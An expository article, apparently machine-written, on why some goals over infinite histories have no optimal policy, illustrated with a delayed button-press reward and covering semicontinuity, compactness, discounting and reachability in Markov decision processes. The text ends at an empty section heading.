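# Goals over infinite histories for which no optimal policy exists

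## Histories, policies and a goal with no best policy

In decision theory, an optimal policy is a plan of action that does at least as well as every other plan available to the agent. If the agent has finitely many plans, an optimal one exists because at least one plan must have the highest score. An agent that can act forever has infinitely many plans, and there may be no highest score among them. For some goals that depend on an endless course of events, every plan is worse than some other plan, so the agent can keep improving its plan without ever reaching a best one. Examples occur in the theory of gambling, in optimal stopping (the study of when to quit waiting and act) and in the theory of idealised artificial agents. They are awkward for any account of rationality that requires an agent to choose its best option.

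A single button is enough to create a goal with no optimal policy. At each step 1, 2, 3, ..., an agent either waits or presses the button. If it first presses at step t, it receives a reward of 1 - 1/t, and later presses change nothing. An agent that never presses gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) published the example in this form as Example 15 of *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their paper is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs all computable hypotheses about its surroundings, and they use the example to warn about which goals one can give it.

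| First press at step | Payoff | Extra payoff for waiting one more step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |
| never | 0 | |

Pressing at step t + 1 instead of step t raises the payoff by 1/t - 1/(t + 1), which equals 1/(t(t + 1)). This gain shrinks quickly, to about a millionth by step 1,000, but it never reaches zero, so no step is the best one to press at. Never pressing isn't best either, because its payoff is 0, the lowest possible, which only pressing at step 1 shares. These are the only options, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter remark that pressing eventually is plainly wise, yet "it is always better to do it one time step later".

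### Histories, environments and policies

The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. The resulting sequence of actions and observations is a history, which is finite if it stops at some step and infinite if it continues forever. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation, given the history so far and the latest action. In the button example the observations carry no information, so we can write a history as a string of 0s for waits and 1s for presses. Any history that begins 0010110 has its first press at step 3, so its value is 2/3 whatever follows.

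A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every finite history, or a probability to each action if the agent randomises. Before the first press there is only one finite history of each length, the one made up entirely of waits. A policy that doesn't randomise therefore boils down to a single choice: the step of the first press, or never. (Words differ between fields. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*, call a policy a strategy and an infinite history a run, and keep "history" for the finite kind.)

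A utility function assigns a number to each infinite history, and the value of a policy is the expected utility of the history it produces. In the button example, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every policy has a definite value. The agent can therefore compare any two policies, but no policy is best. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) describes a different problem, for agents whose hypotheses include all computable environments. If such an agent's utility function is unbounded, then under the paper's assumptions the expected utility of every policy is undefined, and the agent cannot even compare two policies.

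### An optimal value that no policy has

The supremum of a set of numbers is the least number that no member exceeds. The maximum is the largest member. If a set has a maximum, that number is also its supremum, but a set can have a supremum without having a maximum. The payoffs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on are an example. None of them exceeds 1, but for any number below 1, some payoff is larger. For instance, every press after step 200 gives a payoff above 0.995. The supremum is therefore 1, and the set has no maximum because 1 is not one of the payoffs.

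The standard definition of the optimal value is the supremum of the payoffs of all policies. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses this definition and calls a policy optimal if its payoff equals that value. The name is a little misleading, because the optimal value exists whenever payoffs are bounded, even if no policy achieves it. In the button example, the optimal value is 1, but there is no optimal policy.

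Randomising doesn't help. Write q(t) for the probability that the first press comes at step t, and q(never) for the probability that no press ever comes. These probabilities add up to 1, so the value of the policy is

Σ q(t) × (1 - 1/t) = 1 - q(never) - Σ q(t)/t.

Choosing at random when to press also gives a value below 1, because every possible outcome is worth less than 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step and presses on the first heads gets a value of 1 - ln 2, about 0.31. If it presses with probability 1 in 100 at each step, the value is about 0.95, and with probability 1 in 1,000 it is about 0.993. If the probability is zero, the agent never presses and gets 0.

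The agent can still have a policy that comes close to optimal. A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value falls short of the optimal value by less than a chosen margin epsilon. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) requires this after every finite history, not only at the start. A plan to press at step 101 is good enough for a margin of 0.01, and a plan to press at step 1,001 is good enough for 0.001. In any problem with a finite optimal value, for every margin above zero, some policy meets it. Otherwise the policies' values would have an upper bound smaller than the optimal value, which is by definition their smallest upper bound.

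### The jump at the end

The lack of an optimal policy has to do with how the utility function treats similar histories. Two histories are close if they agree for a long time before they first differ. For example, the history in which the agent presses at step 1,000 and the history in which it never presses agree for the first 999 steps. As t grows, the history "press at step t" agrees with "never press" for longer, without limit, and so approaches it. The utility of "press at step t" rises towards 1 as t grows, but the utility of "never press" is 0.

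Mathematicians call a utility function continuous if this cannot happen. Wyeth and Hutter's definition gives an exact test. Take a history, and consider all the histories that share its first n steps. Among their utilities there is a greatest lower bound and a supremum. The function is continuous at that history if both numbers close in on its own utility as n grows. Now apply the test to "never press". The histories that begin with n waits include "never press" itself, with utility 0, and also presses so late that their utility is as near to 1 as one likes. The two numbers are 0 and 1 for every n, however large, and they never close in on anything. Every other history passes. Once the agent has pressed, the rest of the string makes no difference, so all histories that agree up to and including that press have the same utility. The function breaks at one history out of uncountably many, and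 that is enough to remove the optimal policy. (If the utility function is continuous everywhere, Wyeth and Hutter show, an optimal policy exists.)

The direction of the break also matters. If never pressing had a payoff of 1 and everything else stayed the same, the function would be continuous and never pressing would be optimal. If its payoff were 5, the function would jump upwards at the end, and never pressing would still be optimal. Only a drop leaves no optimal policy, because each improvement moves closer to never pressing, which then has a lower payoff. An agent that prefers waiting at every step, because a higher payoff is always still available, never presses and gets 0.

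Much therefore depends on the reward for going on forever, which whoever sets up the problem has to specify. Ferguson's lecture notes *Optimal Stopping and Applications* define a stopping problem by the random variables that the agent observes, a reward for stopping at each step, and a separate reward for never stopping. In his house-selling problem, the owner pays a fixed cost for each day's offer, and never selling has a reward of minus infinity. In his coin game, the player may stop after any toss of a fair coin and collect the fraction of heads so far, and never stopping has a reward of 1/2. In both problems, the reward for never stopping is the limit that the rewards for stopping approach as the agent waits longer. In the button example, the rewards for stopping approach 1, but the reward for never stopping is 0.

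### The same shape in Markov decision processes

Much of the literature works with Markov decision processes, or MDPs, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, possibly with an element of chance. The button example fits this form if the state includes the time, because the reward for pressing depends on it. There is a state for each step, plus a final state in which the agent has already pressed. In state t, waiting gives no reward and leads to state t + 1, while pressing gives a reward of 1 - 1/t and leads to the final state. This MDP has infinitely many states, and Mayr and Munday point out that in such MDPs there may be no optimal policy even for a goal as simple as reaching a target. With finitely many states and transitions, optimal policies always exist for the goals they study, which concern the level of reward that an agent keeps returning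 to or eventually stays above.

Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs contains an earlier example similar to the button, and Xia, Guo and Cao (2020) discuss it in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*. The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i the agent can move to the next state for no reward, or stay and collect 1 - 1/i. The score is the long-run average reward per step. A stationary policy chooses its action based only on the present state. A stationary policy that settles in state i averages 1 - 1/i, and one that always moves on averages 0, as with the button. Xia and colleagues treat two stationary policies as close when they choose the same actions in the first k states, for large k. Policies that settle in later and later states therefore get closer to "always move on", and their averages approach 1, but "always move on" itself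 averages 0.

They compare it with a similar problem in which staying in state i costs 1/i, moving on costs nothing, and the agent wants a low average cost. Here the average is continuous, and the best policy is "always move on", at a cost of 0. The options for settling rank the same in both problems, since a reward of 1 - 1/i is 1 minus a cost of 1/i, but the value of moving on forever differs.

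But Puterman's problem, unlike the button, has an optimal policy if nonstationary policies are allowed. The agent stays i times in state i and then moves on. Its rewards run 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on, the zeros get rarer, and the average tends to 1. This policy isn't stationary because the agent has to remember how long it has been in its present state. Whether an optimal policy exists can therefore depend on which policies are allowed. The button gives its reward only once, so the agent can't take it at one step and still gain by waiting, and no optimal policy exists even with unlimited memory or randomness.

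Nor does the failure need infinitely many states, if the goal combines the rewards in a strange enough way. Flesch and colleagues built an MDP with three states in which the agent faces the same choice at every odd step: a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step, or 0 now and 1 at the next. The payoff is a weighted average of rewards over all time, with a weight of zero on each single step, so only the long-run pattern counts. Half of the total weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. The other half falls on the even steps, but in such a way that the multiples of 4 carry all of it, and so do the multiples of 8, of 16, and of every higher power of 2. (Ordinary probabilities can't behave like this. Flesch and colleagues use weights that have to add up only over finitely many sets at a time.)

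To earn the second half in full, the agent therefore needs to choose the delayed reward only once in every 2^n steps, for any n. Each delay gives up a reward at an odd step, so the total payoff is 1 - 1/2^n, which gives 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on as the delays become rarer. An agent that never chooses the delayed reward loses the whole second half and gets only 1/2. The optimal value is 1, and Flesch and colleagues prove that no policy attains it, randomised or not. The policy at the limit is mediocre here rather than the worst, but the payoff still drops at the limit as before, and this time the rewards don't grow the longer the agent waits.

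### Uncomputable, unknown and tied policies

Having no optimal policy is different from having one that no program can compute. AIXI in its usual form is an example of the second case. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, assume bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, and weights on later rewards that have a finite sum. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy exists in every environment they consider. AIXI is defined as an optimal policy for one particular mixture of environments, but no program can compute it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for one choice of the universal computer on which AIXI's hypotheses run, even the epsilon-optimal policies for a certain fixed margin (1/9 in his proof) are at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, the question of whether a given program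 ever stops. In the button example, a near-optimal policy can be found with one division, but even unlimited computing power would not find an optimal one, because none exists.

Having no best policy also differs from not knowing which policy is best. Ferguson describes a doctor who must treat a series of patients with either a standard treatment, whose cure rate is known, or a new one, whose cure rate is unknown. One treatment is at least as good as the other for every patient, and the doctor would use it throughout if she knew which it was, so evidence helps her. In the button example, the agent knows every payoff before it starts, so it has nothing to learn.

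Ties are the mildest of these difficulties. When two actions are both optimal, which Leike and Hutter call an argmax tie, the definition of AIXI doesn't single out one policy, but the agent loses nothing by choosing either action. In the button example, every policy gives the agent less than some other policy would.

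## When a best policy must exist

The button example has no optimal policy because its utility drops at "never press". An optimal policy always exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the utility function is bounded and upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that utility can jump up at the limit of a sequence of histories, but cannot drop below the value it approaches along the sequence. Under these conditions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it never randomises.

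The proof resembles the textbook proof that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. It takes a sequence of deterministic policies whose values rise towards their supremum, finds a policy that they converge to, and shows that this policy's value is no lower than the supremum.

### Finding a limit policy

Two deterministic policies are close if they choose the same actions after every short history. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) measure this closeness by setting the distance between two policies that first differ at step T to e^(-T).

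With two actions and two observations, a policy makes one choice at step 1. At step 2 it makes four, one for each pair of first action and first observation, and at step 3 it makes sixteen. That is 21 choices with two options each, so there are 2^21, or about 2.1 million, possible policies for the first three steps. The number grows very quickly with each step, but the argument only requires that it be finite for any given number of steps, which it is.

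In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many fill in step 1 the same way, because there are only finitely many ways to fill it in. Of these, infinitely many also agree on step 2, and we can keep narrowing the sequence this way, one round for each step. At each step, the limit policy makes the choices shared by all policies left after that round. We get a subsequence that converges to it by picking one policy from those left after each round, always further along the original sequence than the last pick. The nth pick agrees with the limit policy for the first n steps. So every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy, a property called compactness.

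Compactness depends on which policies count as close, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also cautions. If two policies were close only when they agreed after every history, "press at step 1,000" and "press at step 1,001" would be as far apart as any other two policies, and a sequence of later and later presses would have no limit. Under Lattimore and Hutter's distance, the sequence converges to "never press".

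### Why the limit policy is good enough

If two deterministic policies agree for the first n steps, every history of n steps has the same probability under both, because that probability depends only on the environment and the policies' actions during those steps. Any quantity that depends only on the first n steps therefore has the same expected value under both policies.

Utility depends on the whole history, so the proof replaces it with a ceiling that depends only on the first n steps. A history's n-step ceiling is the supremum of the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps. This ceiling is never below the history's own utility. It cannot rise as n grows, because fewer histories share a longer beginning. If the utility function is upper semicontinuous, the ceiling converges to the history's utility.

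Write u for the utility function, u_n for the n-step ceiling, V for the value of a policy and S for the supremum of the values. Let the policies π_1, π_2, ... have values that approach S, and let them converge to π. Fix n. Once k is large enough, π_k agrees with π for the first n steps, and so

V(π_k) ≤ (expected u_n under π_k) = (expected u_n under π).

As k grows, the left side approaches S, so S is at most the expected value of u_n under π for every n. As n grows, the ceilings fall to u, and because u is bounded, their expected values fall to the expected value of u, which is V(π). So S ≤ V(π). Since no deterministic policy has a value above S, V(π) equals S.

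In the button example, S is 1 and π is "never press". The n-step ceiling of "never press" is 1 for every n, so the inequality holds for each fixed n (1 ≤ 1). But the ceiling never falls to 0, the utility of never pressing, so the last step of the proof fails.

The assumption that utility is bounded is partly redundant. Infinite histories built from finitely many actions and observations also form a compact space, and *Continuous Positional Payoffs* (2020) uses this to show that the values of a continuous payoff form a compact set of numbers. By the same reasoning, an upper semicontinuous utility function with finite values has a largest value, so it is already bounded above. The lower bound only keeps expected utilities finite.

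### Discounted rewards

The best-known utility functions that satisfy the theorem are discounted sums. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that utility is r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + ..., where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If two histories agree for n steps, their first n rewards are the same. Even if one history then has a reward of 1 forever and the other has 0 forever, their utilities differ by only

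γ^n + γ^(n+1) + γ^(n+2) + ... = γ^n/(1 - γ).

This goes to zero as n grows, so the utility function is continuous. For γ = 0.9, the bound is 10 × 0.9^n.

| Steps on which two histories agree | Largest possible difference in utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.49 |
| 22 | 0.985 |
| 44 | 0.097 |
| 66 | 0.0096 |
| 100 | 0.00027 |

Discounting gives the button example a best policy. With γ = 0.9, pressing at step t is worth 0.9^(t-1) × (1 - 1/t), which is 0.45 at step 2, 0.54 at step 3, 0.547 at step 4 and 0.525 at step 5. The agent should press at step 4. Very late presses are now worth almost nothing, so there is no drop at "never press". With weaker discounting the best press comes later: steps 10 and 11 tie for γ = 0.99, and step 32 is best for γ = 0.999. (Whether an agent ought to discount at all is a separate question.)

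The weights don't have to shrink geometrically, as long as their sum is finite. If step t has weight 1/t², the weights after step n add up to a little less than 1/n. Two histories then have to agree for about 100 steps to guarantee that their utilities are within 0.01 of each other, and for about 10,000 steps to guarantee 0.0001. Geometric weights with γ = 0.9 require only 66 and 110 steps. Lattimore and Hutter note that among the commonly used weights, only hyperbolic ones, such as 1/(1 + κt) for a constant κ, have an infinite sum.

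### Published versions and their assumptions

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem is about agents that maximise a weighted sum of rewards. They assume finitely many actions and observations, and rewards between 0 and 1. They also assume that, for each policy, the expected weighted reward from step t onwards goes to zero as t grows. This is true whenever the weights have a finite sum, but they chose the weaker assumption to include some problems without discounting.

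The condition is too weak for those problems. The undiscounted button example satisfies it, because an agent that presses at step 50 has nothing left to collect afterwards, and an agent that never presses has nothing to collect at any point. Yet the example has no optimal policy. The mistake is in the proof that values are continuous. Lattimore and Hutter take two policies that agree until step t and bound the difference between their values by what each can still collect after that. This amount goes to zero for any fixed policy. But the second policy can change as t grows, and there is always one that agrees with "never press" until step t and then presses for a reward of nearly 1.

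Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, fix this with a stronger condition. They require that the supremum, over all policies, of the expected weighted reward from step t onwards go to zero as t grows. In the undiscounted button example this supremum stays at 1, so the theorem no longer applies.

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike relies on their theorem and explains what each of his assumptions is for. The sets of actions and observations (with rewards counted among the observations) are finite, so only finitely many deterministic policies differ within the first t steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, but any other bounds would do if the environment's probabilities add up to 1, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding another constant then doesn't change which policies are optimal. The discount weights have a finite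 sum and are computable, but he needs computability only for his results on what programs can compute.

Wyeth and Hutter define utility without using rewards. Their existence result for continuous utility functions, which they state for non-negative values, relies on compactness and continuity, much as Lattimore and Hutter's does. Some of the environments they consider may stop at a finite step, so they also assign utilities to finite histories and extend the definition of continuity to cover them. Under this definition, a history that stops very late must have nearly the same utility as an infinite history that begins the same way. If every history is infinite, the upper half of their continuity condition is enough to guarantee an optimal policy, since the proof above never uses the lower half.

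Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove a version for MDPs in which the payoff can have several components, such as time and cost. Their Theorem 7.6 requires the payoff to be continuous, though it may be infinite on some histories, and its square to have a finite expected value under every policy. The expected payoffs of the policies in any closed set, meaning one that contains the limits of its own convergent sequences, then form a compact set. If the payoff is a single number, the compact set has a largest member, so the closed set contains a best policy.

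Main and Randour handle very large payoffs by capping the payoff f at a high level M. The part above M adds at most √(E[f²] · P(f ≥ M)) to the expected value, and a single large M makes this small for every policy. The capped payoff is bounded and continuous. They leave open whether a finite expected payoff is enough without a finite expected square.

A best policy may not exist if the set of allowed policies is not closed. In the version of the button example where never pressing yields 1, never pressing is optimal. If the agent may use only policies that press at some step, it again has no best policy, because the limit of those policies, never pressing, is not among them. Main and Randour show that the set of all deterministic policies is closed.

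### Leaving out an assumption

Suppose the agent has infinitely many actions because it can name any whole number, once, and receives that number as its utility. The next number is always better than the one it names. The optimal value is infinite, but every deterministic policy has a finite value, so none of them is optimal.

This game has both unbounded utility and infinitely many actions. If naming n gives utility 1 - 1/n instead, utility is bounded but there are still infinitely many actions. The utilities are now the same as in the button example, with an optimal value of 1 that no policy reaches. But here the utility function is continuous, because histories that share their first step have the same utility. Compactness fails because the policies "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on all differ at the first step, so no subsequence converges. Lattimore and Hutter accept that without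 finite action sets they would have to use epsilon-optimal policies.

An infinite action set doesn't prevent an optimal policy from existing if the good actions stay within a bounded range. For example, if an agent can name any real number x and receives x(2 - x), only the numbers from 0 to 2 do at least as well as 0, and the best is 1. *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes* (2017) proves a general version of this result. An optimal policy exists, even with unbounded rewards, if the policies at least as good as some benchmark policy lie in a compact set and the expected total reward is upper semicontinuous on that set.

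For discounted problems, *Compactly Restrictable Metric Policy Optimization Problems* (2022) proves that an optimal policy exists by considering one step at a time. The optimal value of a state is the supremum, over the available actions, of the reward now plus γ times the optimal value of the next state. Under the paper's assumptions, the optimal value is upper semicontinuous, and in each state some action reaches the supremum. An agent that always takes such an action follows an optimal policy.

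Having countably infinitely many observations is less of a problem than having infinitely many actions. The agent still has finitely many options after each history, so the argument for a limit policy works if we go through the histories one at a time. Over any fixed number of steps, some finite set of observations covers nearly all of the probability, whatever the agent does. The agent can keep choosing higher-numbered actions, but it can't control its observations in this way.

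Now suppose the choice is still to press or wait, and rewards are still discounted, but the reward for pressing grows over time. With γ = 0.9, let pressing at step t give a reward of (1 - 1/t)/0.9^(t-1). Its discounted value is 1 - 1/t, exactly as in the original button example. If the reward for pressing instead doubles at each step, its discounted value grows by a factor of 1.8 with every wait, and the optimal value is infinite.

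Unbounded rewards aren't a problem if they grow slowly enough. A reward of t for pressing at step t has a discounted value of t × 0.9^(t-1), which peaks at about 3.87 at steps 9 and 10 and then falls towards zero. The discounted sum is continuous as long as the largest possible rewards at each step have a finite discounted sum.

Even when the payoff is continuous, the expected payoff can change discontinuously with the policy if it can be infinite. In an example by Main and Randour, an agent can either try to reach a target, which succeeds with probability 1/2, or stay put, and the payoff is the number of steps until it arrives. An agent that tries n times and then stays put forever has a 1/2^n chance of never arriving, so its expected number of steps is infinite. As n grows, these policies approach "always try", whose expected number of steps is 2.

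### Why randomising does not help

The proof found the best deterministic policy, which leaves open whether a randomised policy could do better. An agent that randomises could toss all its coins before step 1 and write down the results. After that it would simply follow a deterministic policy. A randomised policy is therefore a lottery over deterministic policies, and its value is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. (The equivalence of tossing coins in advance and tossing them along the way is known as Kuhn's theorem.)

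Randomising doesn't raise the optimal value, because an average can't exceed the supremum of the numbers that go into it. It also can't reach a finite optimal value that every deterministic policy misses. The shortfall of a randomised policy is the average of the shortfalls of the deterministic policies in its lottery. Those are all above zero, so their average is too, even if the lottery includes infinitely many policies. Main and Randour prove the general result that if expected payoffs are finite under every policy, then for each randomised policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

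The argument holds only when values are finite. Suppose that pressing at step t is worth t, without discounting, and never pressing is worth 0. Every deterministic policy then has a finite value. But if the agent presses at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, at step 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. This randomised policy reaches the optimal value, which no deterministic policy can do. Choosing the number with these same probabilities also reaches the infinite optimal value in the game of naming a whole number.

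Randomising can also help an agent that has to meet two requirements at once. Main and Randour describe a commuter who can cycle or take a train that a strike often delays. She wants a more than 90% chance of arriving within 40 minutes and an average journey of under 27 minutes. No deterministic policy achieves both, but she can do so by choosing at random between two plans: keep trying the train, or try it twice and then cycle.

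Agents can also have a computational reason to randomise. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) studies agents that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the device itself. Deterministic optimal policies exist for these agents, but programs with access to the oracle typically can't compute them. Such programs can compute an optimal policy that sometimes randomises between actions of equal value. Randomising doesn't increase expected utility, but it means the agent doesn't have to work out whether two actions are exactly tied.

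### Sufficient, not necessary

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. A drop in utility prevents an optimal policy from existing only if the agent can keep improving its policy by moving towards the drop. If the original example had a second button that gave a utility of 2 when pressed at step 1, the utility function would still drop at "never press", but pressing the second button at once would be optimal. Many goals of eventually reaching something also have discontinuous utility functions and still have an optimal policy.

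## Goals of reaching something eventually

Some goals are all or nothing, meaning that a history has utility 1 if it satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a policy is then the probability that its history satisfies the goal. A safety goal, such as "never press the button", requires that something never happen. An eventuality goal, such as "press the button at some point", requires that something happen at some finite time, with no deadline.

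An observer can learn from a finite history that an agent has broken a safety goal or satisfied an eventuality goal. Either happens at a particular step, and nothing the agent does later can reverse it. But the observer can't learn from a finite history that the agent has failed an eventuality goal, because however long the agent has waited, it might still press later.

### Closed and open sets of histories

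We can describe a goal by the set of histories that satisfy it. The set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. It is open if, for each member, every history that agrees with that member for long enough is also in the set. Alpern and Schneider note in *Defining Liveness* (1985) that the safety goals are exactly the closed sets. Manna and Pnueli prove in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990) that the eventuality goals, which they call "guarantee properties", are exactly the open sets.

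The set of histories that satisfy an eventuality goal is open, because if a history satisfies the goal by step n, so does every history that shares its first n steps. Conversely, every open set corresponds to an eventuality goal, because each of its members has a beginning that guarantees membership, and the goal is to complete any such beginning. Safety goals correspond to closed sets, because a set is closed exactly when its complement is open, and the complement of a safety goal is an eventuality goal. For example, the complement of "never press" is "press at some point".

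Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, which is easy to confuse with eventuality. A goal is live if every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. Live goals are the dense sets, while eventuality goals are the open sets. "Press at some point" is both live and open. "Press infinitely often" is live but not open, because no finite number of presses guarantees it. "Press at step 1" is open but not live, because an agent that waits at step 1 can no longer satisfy it.

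Safety goals have upper semicontinuous utility functions. The n-step ceiling of a history is the highest utility still possible after its first n steps. Once an agent breaks a safety goal, the ceiling falls to 0 and stays there. If the agent never breaks the goal, the ceiling and the utility are both 1. The ceiling therefore always converges to the utility, and with finitely many actions and observations every safety goal has an optimal policy.

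For "press at some point", the ceiling stays at 1 after any number of waits, but the history "never press" has utility 0. The utility function is therefore not upper semicontinuous, and the same is true for every eventuality goal without a deadline. By contrast, the first 100 steps always determine whether "press by step 100" is met, so the set of histories that satisfy it is both open and closed, and its utility function is continuous.

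Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extend this classification to goals with more than two possible scores. They call a scoring rule safe if every overestimate of the score can be refuted by some finite part of the history, and they prove that this is equivalent to upper semicontinuity. The payoff in the button example is not safe. If an agent never presses, the claim that it will score at least 1/2 is false, but no number of waits refutes it. Underestimates are easier to refute. For example, a press at step 10 refutes the claim that the score will be at most 1/2. The button payoff is thus a graded version of an eventuality goal. With discounted sums of rewards, a finite part of the history can refute any overestimate or underestimate. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, prove that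 this property characterises discounting in their general sense.

### Why finite MDPs have an optimal policy

The utility function of "press at some point" drops at "never press", but an optimal policy still exists, because pressing at step 1 satisfies the goal with certainty. More generally, an agent that wants to reach a target in an MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy if it knows the transition probabilities.

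An optimal policy exists because the agent needs only stationary (memoryless) policies. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 2^10, or 1,024, deterministic memoryless policies, and one of these must have the highest probability of reaching the target. We must still show that no policy with memory does better.

We can show this by discounting and then letting the discounting fade. Let T be the step at which the agent reaches the target, and suppose that reaching it pays γ^T, while never reaching it pays 0. For each γ below 1, an optimal policy exists by the argument of the last section. It can be memoryless, because whenever the agent is in a given state, it faces the same remaining problem apart from a constant factor. Now let γ take the values 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Since there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, at least one of them, π*, is optimal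 for infinitely many of these values. For any policy π and any of these values of γ,

(expected γ^T under π) ≤ (expected γ^T under π*) ≤ (probability that π* reaches the target).

As γ approaches 1, the left side approaches the probability that π reaches the target. So π* is at least as likely to reach the target as any other policy, with or without memory.

This argument covers a single eventuality goal with known probabilities. If the agent also has a second objective, or must learn the probabilities, there may again be no optimal policy.

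### Infinitely many states

Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent starts in state 1. In state n it can "go", which reaches the target with probability 1 - 2^(-n) and otherwise fails for good, or it can "wait", which leads to state n + 1. Going at once succeeds half the time. Waiting until state 10 raises the probability of success to about 0.999, and waiting until state 20 to about 0.999999. The optimal value is 1, but no policy achieves it, because going can fail in any state and an agent that waits forever never reaches the target.

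The proof for finite MDPs fails here because there are infinitely many memoryless policies. With discounting, going in state n is worth γ^n × (1 - 2^(-n)). The best state to go in is 3 for γ = 0.9, 6 for γ = 0.99 and 9 for γ = 0.999. The best n grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for infinitely many terms of a sequence of discount factors approaching 1.

This example is the button example with probabilities in place of payoffs. Every history now has utility 0 or 1, and the agent waits for a better chance of success instead of a larger reward. The example depends on chance, because in an environment without it, every deterministic policy reaches the target with probability 0 or 1. With only two possible values, some deterministic policy must achieve the highest, and randomising can't improve on it.

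The infinitely many states don't have to be visible to the agent. Suppose that the agent observes only "nothing yet", "success" or "failure", while the environment counts the waits and uses the count to set the probability that going succeeds. This isn't an MDP with those three observations as its states, because the effect of going depends on the number of earlier waits and not only on the latest observation. The policies still form a compact set, because there are only two actions and three observations, but none of them is optimal.

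An agent that can't see the count has to keep it in memory. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) studies MDPs with a finite part and a counter, and compares policies that read the counter with policies that store its value. If the counter has an upper limit, finite memory is enough to replace it, but without a limit the agent may need infinite memory. In this example, the agent can get close to the optimal value with finite memory, because it only has to count to the step when it plans to go.

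It can also manage without counting, by going with a fixed probability p at each step. Its probability of success is then

Σ p(1 - p)^(n-1) × (1 - 2^(-n)) = 1/(1 + p).

This is 0.5 if the agent goes at once, about 0.99 for p = 0.01, and about 0.999 for p = 0.001. As in the button example, a smaller p is better as long as it is above 0, but at p = 0 the agent never goes.

When there is an opponent, an optimal policy may not exist even with only finitely many states. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) cite a game called Hide-or-Run in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*. A runner wants to get home past an opponent who has one snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs while the opponent simultaneously throws or holds. The runner is hit only if he runs just as the opponent throws. If he runs with probability p > 0 in each round, he gets home with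 probability at least 1 - p, so a smaller p gives a better guarantee. But if p is 0, the opponent can hold the snowball forever, and the runner never gets home.

In an MDP with infinitely many states, an optimal policy still exists for a safety goal, which is a goal of avoiding something forever, if each state has finitely many possible successors (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, 2017). The agent always moves to the successor from which it has the highest probability of avoiding that thing forever. The same rule doesn't work for reaching a target. In the go-or-wait example, the optimal value of every state is 1, because the agent can always wait longer before going. Waiting keeps the optimal value at 1 and going lowers it, so an agent that followed the rule would wait forever and never reach the target.

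With infinitely many successors, safety goals can also lack an optimal policy. Suppose the agent names a whole number i in each round, and a disaster follows with probability 2^(-i). The agent can keep the total risk below 1 in 1,000 by naming 11, 12, 13 and so on, because the risks add up to 2^(-10). Starting from a higher number is always safer, so no policy is optimal. An agent that names the same number in every round, however large, will eventually have a disaster with probability 1.

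### Near-optimal policies for reaching a target

Epsilon-optimal policies always exist for these goals, though they could in principle be very complicated. For reaching a target, the simplest kind is enough. Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, proved that in every MDP with countably many states, and for every margin epsilon, a single deterministic memoryless policy is epsilon-optimal from every starting state. In the go-or-wait example with a margin of 0.01, one such policy is to wait in states 1 to 6 and go in all later states. It fails with probability at most 2^(-7), which is less than 0.01, from any starting state. Ornstein also proved that if any optimal policy exists, a memoryless optimal policy exists.

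The agent can also set itself a deadline with an arbitrarily small loss of value. For any policy, the probability of reaching the target within n steps rises towards the probability of ever reaching it as n grows. So if a policy is less than epsilon/2 below the optimal value, some finite deadline lowers its probability of success by less than another epsilon/2, which keeps the total loss below epsilon. The deadline needed depends on the problem and on epsilon. In the go-or-wait example, 7 steps are enough to come within 0.01 of the optimal value, and 20 are enough to come within one in a million.

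Simple policies may not be enough against an opponent. Kiefer and colleagues (2022) construct a game in which the agent has at most two actions in each state, the opponent sometimes has infinitely many, and the agent can reach its target with probability 1 from everywhere. But if the agent uses only a step count and a finite private memory, the opponent can push the agent's probability of success arbitrarily close to 0, even if the agent randomises.

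### Visiting a target infinitely often

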